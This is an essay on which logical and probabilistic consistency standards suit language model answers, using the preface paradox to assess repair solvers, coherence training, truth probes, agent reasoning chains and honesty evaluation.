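The strictest candidate standard is full consistency, which requires that all of a model's unhedged answers could be true together. It lets testers detect errors without knowing the correct answer or measuring the model's confidence, because a contradiction proves that at least one answer is false. The standard also suits readers who use the answers as premises, which is how defenders of consistency think people use their beliefs.

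A developer could instead require only coherent credences and treat flat answers as rough signs of confidence. Both sides of the preface dispute accept this requirement, and it never forces a model to deny that it makes mistakes. But most users receive flat answers. A model with a credence of 0.5 in both a claim and its negation has coherent credences, but if it answers "yes" to both, its answers are useless.

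A threshold standard fills this gap. The developer states a threshold, such as 0.95, and requires that some probability function give each of the model's answers at least that probability. This permits the 300 claims and the admission, but excludes any inconsistent set of fewer than twenty answers. Users also learn how much confidence an unhedged answer is supposed to express. The standard's weakness is that it checks only the logical form of the answers, so a model can pass even if its credences do not justify them.

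The remaining option is to require consistency within a single argument or task and coherent credences overall. The best argument for it is that inconsistency does the most harm among statements that someone uses together. If the premises of an argument cannot all be true, the argument gives no support to its conclusion, however probable each premise is.

The table shows how the four standards treat some examples, with a threshold of 0.95.

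| Model's output | Full consistency | Coherent credences only | Representable at 0.95 | Consistent within a task, coherent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flight lands at three and also at five, in one travel plan | Fault | Fault only if the credences sum to more than 1 | Fault | Fault |
| The same two times, in unrelated chats | Fault | Fault only if the credences sum to more than 1 | Fault | Fault only if the credences sum to more than 1 |
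| 300 claims at 0.99 and an admission of error at 0.95 | Fault | No fault | No fault | Depends on whether the book is one task |
| Credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, with no flat answer | No fault | Fault | No fault | Fault |

The task-based standard needs a rule for where a task ends. If writing the book is a single task, the author has to withdraw either a claim or the admission, as she would under full consistency. If a task covers only statements used as premises for the same conclusion, she can keep the admission and every claim, because she never draws a conclusion from all 300 claims at once.

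Inconsistent answers are easier to judge in logic puzzles, where the given facts settle what follows. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for checking a series of answers about one problem. A program translates the facts of the problem and each new answer into logical formulas. A solver (a program that determines whether formulas can all be true together) then checks each answer against the facts and the earlier answers. If they conflict, it identifies a group of answers that clash. A conflict means that the model reasoned incorrectly or the program made a translation error, even if each answer was probable on its own.

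Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, similarly suggests testing a model's credences within a fixed role, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it is not clear that its probabilities should agree across roles. This is reasonable for a model playing characters in a story, but a difference in role is a weaker excuse for inconsistency when two people ask for real forecasts and get incompatible ones because one of them first told the model it was an economist.

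### What consistency repair does to a book

Researchers have tried to enforce full consistency with programs that correct a model's answers afterwards. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model about 85 animals and plants and stored its yes-or-no answers with its confidence in each. They also wrote 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". A solver then looked for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty, counting a penalty for each broken rule and each reversed answer. Reversing a more confident answer carried a larger penalty.

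For example, the model's answers had classed a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. They had also classed it as a tree, so reversing "a pine is a plant" would have broken other rules, and the solver reversed "a pine is a vertebrate" instead. Overall, the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed rose from about 72 to 96 per cent. Accuracy, on a scale that penalises both missed truths and accepted falsehoods, rose from 69 to 86.

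This was possible because the original answers were so bad. The model accepted about 98 per cent of the true statements, but only about 54 per cent of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle was a bathroom. Most of the rules connected just two statements, so the solver was mainly removing conflicts between pairs of statements, which no threshold above one half allows. The solver also made mistakes. The model correctly denied that a rat was a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because several weak hints, such as rats having tails, together outweighed it.

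Later systems found the rules in other ways. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) introduced ConCoRD, which uses another language model to judge which answers entail or contradict one another. It needs no retraining, but each answer takes more computation. The paper reports that the best judging model varied with the subject, for reasons that weren't obvious.

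*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that checks a model's answers against rules the model itself produces. REFLEX prompts the model for reasons why each possible answer might be true, checks whether the model labels those reasons true, and then prompts it for reasons for the reasons. The resulting network averages more than 350 statements per question, and a solver reverses some of them to minimize the total penalty for inconsistencies and reversals. This made the network 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent but left the final answers about as accurate overall, so greater consistency does not always make answers more accurate.

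A repair of this kind would work badly on the 300-claim book. Suppose the solver must keep the connection between the claims and the admission, so it has to reverse at least one belief. Let the penalty for reversing a belief be its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the credence.

| Repair | Cost | What the system then believes | Probability of that belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the admission | ln(0.951/0.049) ≈ 2.96 | The book contains no error | 0.049 |
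| Reverse one claim | ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.60 | That particular claim is false | 0.01 |

The solver would reverse the admission because that carries the smaller penalty. The repaired system would then state that it had made no mistake, although the chance that it had made one was about 95 per cent. Kassner and colleagues used scaled confidences, not log-odds, as the penalties in BeliefBank, but the result would be the same because 0.951 is less than 0.99.

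This happens because the solver looks for the single most probable world, meaning one complete way things could be. The world with no errors has a probability of about 0.049, more than any other. A world in which claim 112 is the only error, for example, has a probability of about 0.0005. The solver therefore chooses correctly by its own rule, but the many worlds with errors together have a probability of 0.951. In a short conflict, there are too few of these worlds for this to matter much.

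If the book had 459 claims, the admission would have a probability just above 0.99, so the solver would reverse a claim instead. Because all the claims are equally probable, it would have to pick one arbitrarily and mark it false, even though the author's evidence makes that claim 99 per cent likely to be true. A more cautious system could withdraw everything involved in a conflict. This is Pollock's rule of collective defeat, and *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* points out that it would leave nothing in the book justified.

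Developers could avoid the problem by combining repair with a threshold. At 0.95, a solver would repair only conflicts among fewer than twenty statements, which covers mistakes like the vertebrate pine. It would leave larger conflicts alone unless someone had reason to doubt a particular claim. The system should also calculate its credence in the admission from its credences in the claims, because the admission only reflects the combined doubt about them. The repair above instead treats the admission as a separate opinion that the solver can override.

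Another option is to send the conflict back to the model. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) does this for problems such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. A model translates the problem into formal rules for a solver. If the rules conflict, the solver finds a minimal group of conflicting rules, and the model checks that group against the original text and revises its translation, up to a fixed number of times. This brings in new information instead of comparing confidence. For the book, it would mean following MacFarlane's advice that the author look for the false claim, which works only if the sources can reveal it.

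### Training for coherent credences

A training method that rewards consistent flat answers may teach a model to leave out its admission of error. Training for coherent credences would not, because credences of 0.99 in each claim and 0.951 in the admission obey the rules of probability. Andrews, who tested models' forecasts with Sarkar, proposes using the largest profit a bettor could guarantee as a training penalty.

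The model gives probabilities for events whose logical relations are known, and its penalty is zero exactly when those probabilities are coherent. If the penalty is zero, no further test of the same answers could show that they break the rules of probability. Passing checks on particular rules, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1, does not guarantee this. Andrews recommends asking about each event in several wordings, so that disagreements between wordings also count.

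The penalty can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so it is easy to use on questions about the future. For the same reason, it does not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, so Andrews suggests adding it to other training signals. He did not run a training experiment.

Dragonevskiy ran several experiments, all on small models. In the first, he trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on simple facts. In some runs he also penalised it by the amount that the best possible bettor could win from it. The bettor could exploit a mismatch between a claim and its negation, or between answers to the same question in two formats. On new material, the typical profit from a claim and its negation was 0.003 with the penalty, compared with 0.331 after training on the facts alone.

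The gain in coherence often came with a loss of knowledge. Dragonevskiy trained the model four times with the penalty, and two of the runs ended with accuracy no better than chance on chains of comparisons, such as whether A is taller than C when A is taller than B and B is taller than C. He found that a model could give every claim a credence of 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative, or become nearly certain of claims that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

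He then added another penalty, which he calls an anchor. It applied to claims whose truth he knew, and equaled the squared distance between the model's credence and the truth. The table compares the model before training, after training on facts alone, and after training with both penalties. Each of the last two columns is an average over ten runs.

| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts, betting penalty and anchor |
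|---|---|---|---|
| Typical profit from a claim and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit from two formats of a question | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 73% | 94% | 91% |

With the anchor, eight of the ten runs avoided collapse, and the model became more coherent while losing little or no accuracy. Training on facts alone made it slightly less coherent, so teaching a model more facts does not necessarily make its credences more coherent.

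Dragonevskiy also tried the anchor without the betting penalty. The typical profit from a claim and its negation fell to 0.118, but the profit from two formats did not fall. The betting penalty was therefore needed to make answers agree across formats, and the anchor to keep them informative. Penalties that don't use correct answers are not enough on their own, because some of the training has to use known truths.

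The results are less clear for larger models. One of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed. Four more runs with different penalty weights did not, but that is too few to show that the problem was solved. A low profit against a model of this size may also partly reflect overconfidence, since Dragonevskiy later found that the model was nearly certain of most claims even without this training. The effect carried over to a model from another family and to a way of phrasing negations that was not used in training, but most test questions came from the same templates as the training questions.

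He also tested whether training was necessary by adjusting a model's credences to the nearest coherent ones after it had answered. This raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on claims paired with their negations, but lowered it by about 3 points on questions asked in two formats. Suppose a model gives a true claim a credence of 0.6 in one format and 0.2 in the other. The nearest coherent credence is 0.4 in both. The model's total squared error falls from 0.80 to 0.72, as Joyce's argument implies. But if a credence above one half counts as "yes", the model was right in one format before the adjustment and is wrong in both after it.

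Andrews reports a more encouraging result by Chandak and colleagues. They rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts also became more coherent, although the training did not target coherence. This fits Hofweber and colleagues' view that a system aiming at truth has reason to be coherent. But Dragonevskiy's fact-trained models became less coherent, so the effect may depend on what a model learns and whether the training rewards well-judged uncertainty.

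### A condition on pairs

Researchers have also used coherence to look for what a model believes. In 2022 Collin Burns and others developed a way to train a probe without telling it which statements are true. The probabilities of a statement and its negation, such as "the museum opens on Mondays" and "the museum does not open on Mondays", should sum to 1, so the method looks for a pattern in the model's activations that assigns probabilities this way. Assigning 0.5 to both would also meet this condition, so the method has to discourage patterns that assign every statement a probability near 0.5.

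Researchers often call this a consistency condition, but it concerns credences in a claim and its negation, and Makinson's author should still satisfy it. The author should have a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.01 in its negation, and a credence of 0.951 in the admission of error and 0.049 in its negation. Each pair sums to 1, even though the author's outright beliefs are inconsistent. The method therefore does not assume that a rational system's beliefs are all consistent, so the preface paradox is no objection to it.

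A better objection is that the condition is too easy to meet. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many things other than the model's own beliefs meet it, such as whether a sentence is true in a particular imaginary world or whether most Westerners believe it. Their experiments also showed that the probes were unreliable when statements containing negations were reworded.

Requiring full consistency would not solve this problem. Statements that are true in an imaginary world are consistent with one another, so a probe that tracked what is true in a novel would pass. An honest, fallible believer who admits, as in the preface paradox, that at least one of their beliefs is false would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein require outright beliefs to be logically consistent "or near enough", which leaves room for that believer. But they don't define "near enough", and counting contradictions would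 not be a good definition, because a contradiction among a few statements is worse than one among many.

### What users, agents and evaluators need

Someone who combines a model's claims needs to know how fast the risk of error grows. If a reader uses fifty of the author's independent claims in an argument, the probability that all fifty are true is about 0.61. Deleting the admission of error would make the book consistent, but it wouldn't change that probability, and the reader would lose a warning that combining many claims is risky.

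Credences would help this reader more, but most people do not want to multiply fifty numbers. A model could do it for them by giving its confidence in the conclusion as well as in each claim. It could also mark claims that share a source, because they tend to be true or false together. The credences have to be coherent, or the model's confidence in the conclusion won't match its confidence in the claims.

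Contradictory pairs of statements are worse for users. If a travel plan uses one landing time to book a taxi and another to book a restaurant, at least one booking relies on a false time. Stating how confident the model is in each time doesn't make the plan workable. So users have good reason to demand consistency among the statements that a single plan relies on.

The same applies to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. When a model writes out a chain of reasoning, each step becomes part of the text on which later steps depend, and the final answer may show no sign of the doubts that built up on the way. Dragonevskiy gives a limit for this doubt. Suppose that every step uses the previous conclusion and one further fact, and that the model's credence in each new conclusion is at most δ lower than the rules of probability require. If the doubt about each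 further fact is at most ε, the doubt about the conclusion after *n* steps is at most

initial doubt + *n*(ε + δ).

With an initial doubt of 0.01, ten steps, an ε of 0.01 and a δ of 0.005, the limit on doubt is 0.16. After 66 steps it reaches 1, which allows any credence. For a perfectly coherent agent, with a δ of 0, it would take 99 steps to reach 1. Training for coherence can therefore slow the growth of doubt, but a long chain also needs more reliable facts or checks along the way.

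An unqualified admission of error is often too crude for an agent. Suppose an agent plans a trip using forty independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.99. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.33. The plan probably contains no mistake, so the agent should not say that it does, but it should not assume that the plan is correct either. Before buying a nonrefundable ticket, it should check the assumptions that would do the most harm if wrong. A standard that applies only to the agent's unqualified statements would give it no reason to do this.

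Herrmann and Levinstein see measuring beliefs as a possible way to detect deception, and someone evaluating a model for honesty might take any inconsistency as evidence that it has said something it does not believe. That suspicion is reasonable for a contradictory pair, because at any threshold for belief above one half, coherent credences can support at most one of the two statements. An unsupported statement may be a lie, but it may also be a guess, a change of mind or the result of a different wording.

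The 301 statements in the preface case give no such reason for suspicion, because the author can sincerely believe each of them. If an evaluator penalised models for admitting errors in otherwise confident answers, developers would have an incentive to train the admissions away, which would make their models look more honest on the test but less honest about their reliability.

Proving that a model lied also requires evidence of what it believes apart from what it says, which the assent formula of Hofweber and colleagues cannot provide. Consistent answers don't prove honesty either, since a careful liar can avoid contradicting itself.

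### Could the preface excuse careless errors?

A model with millions of users is bound to make some mistakes, but a developer can use this fact to defend only errors that nobody could have located in advance. If a reader shows Makinson's author that claim 112 is false, the author cannot keep it on the grounds that he expected a mistake somewhere. His credence in that claim should fall below the threshold, and he should withdraw it. Likewise, a chatbot that answers a specific correction by saying that it sometimes makes mistakes has not dealt with the correction.

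Errors can also be easy to locate without a reader's help. Suppose a model writes a report with 300 claims, 30 of which are quotations. It gets about 99 per cent of the ordinary claims right but invents the wording of one quotation in five. It should expect about nine errors. At a threshold of 0.95, it could coherently believe that the report contains as many as fifteen. The report therefore passes the representability test and stays within the limit on admitted errors, but the quotations should be left out because each has only a 0.8 probability of being accurate.

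If a true claim earns one point and a false one loses nineteen, a quotation with an 80% chance of being accurate has an expected score of 0.8 − 3.8 = −3. The model would raise its expected score by 90 points by leaving out all thirty quotations, or it could look them up. Admitting that the report may contain errors would not change this. To detect the problem, testers need to measure accuracy separately for each kind of claim, which requires checking the claims against the world.

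The threshold also affects how much carelessness the defence can excuse. If a model gives 100 drug doses, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct, a threshold of 0.95 allows all of them, although about five are probably wrong. A developer who raised the threshold for doses to 0.999 would have to improve the model or let it decline to answer, and would expect no more than one wrong dose in a thousand.
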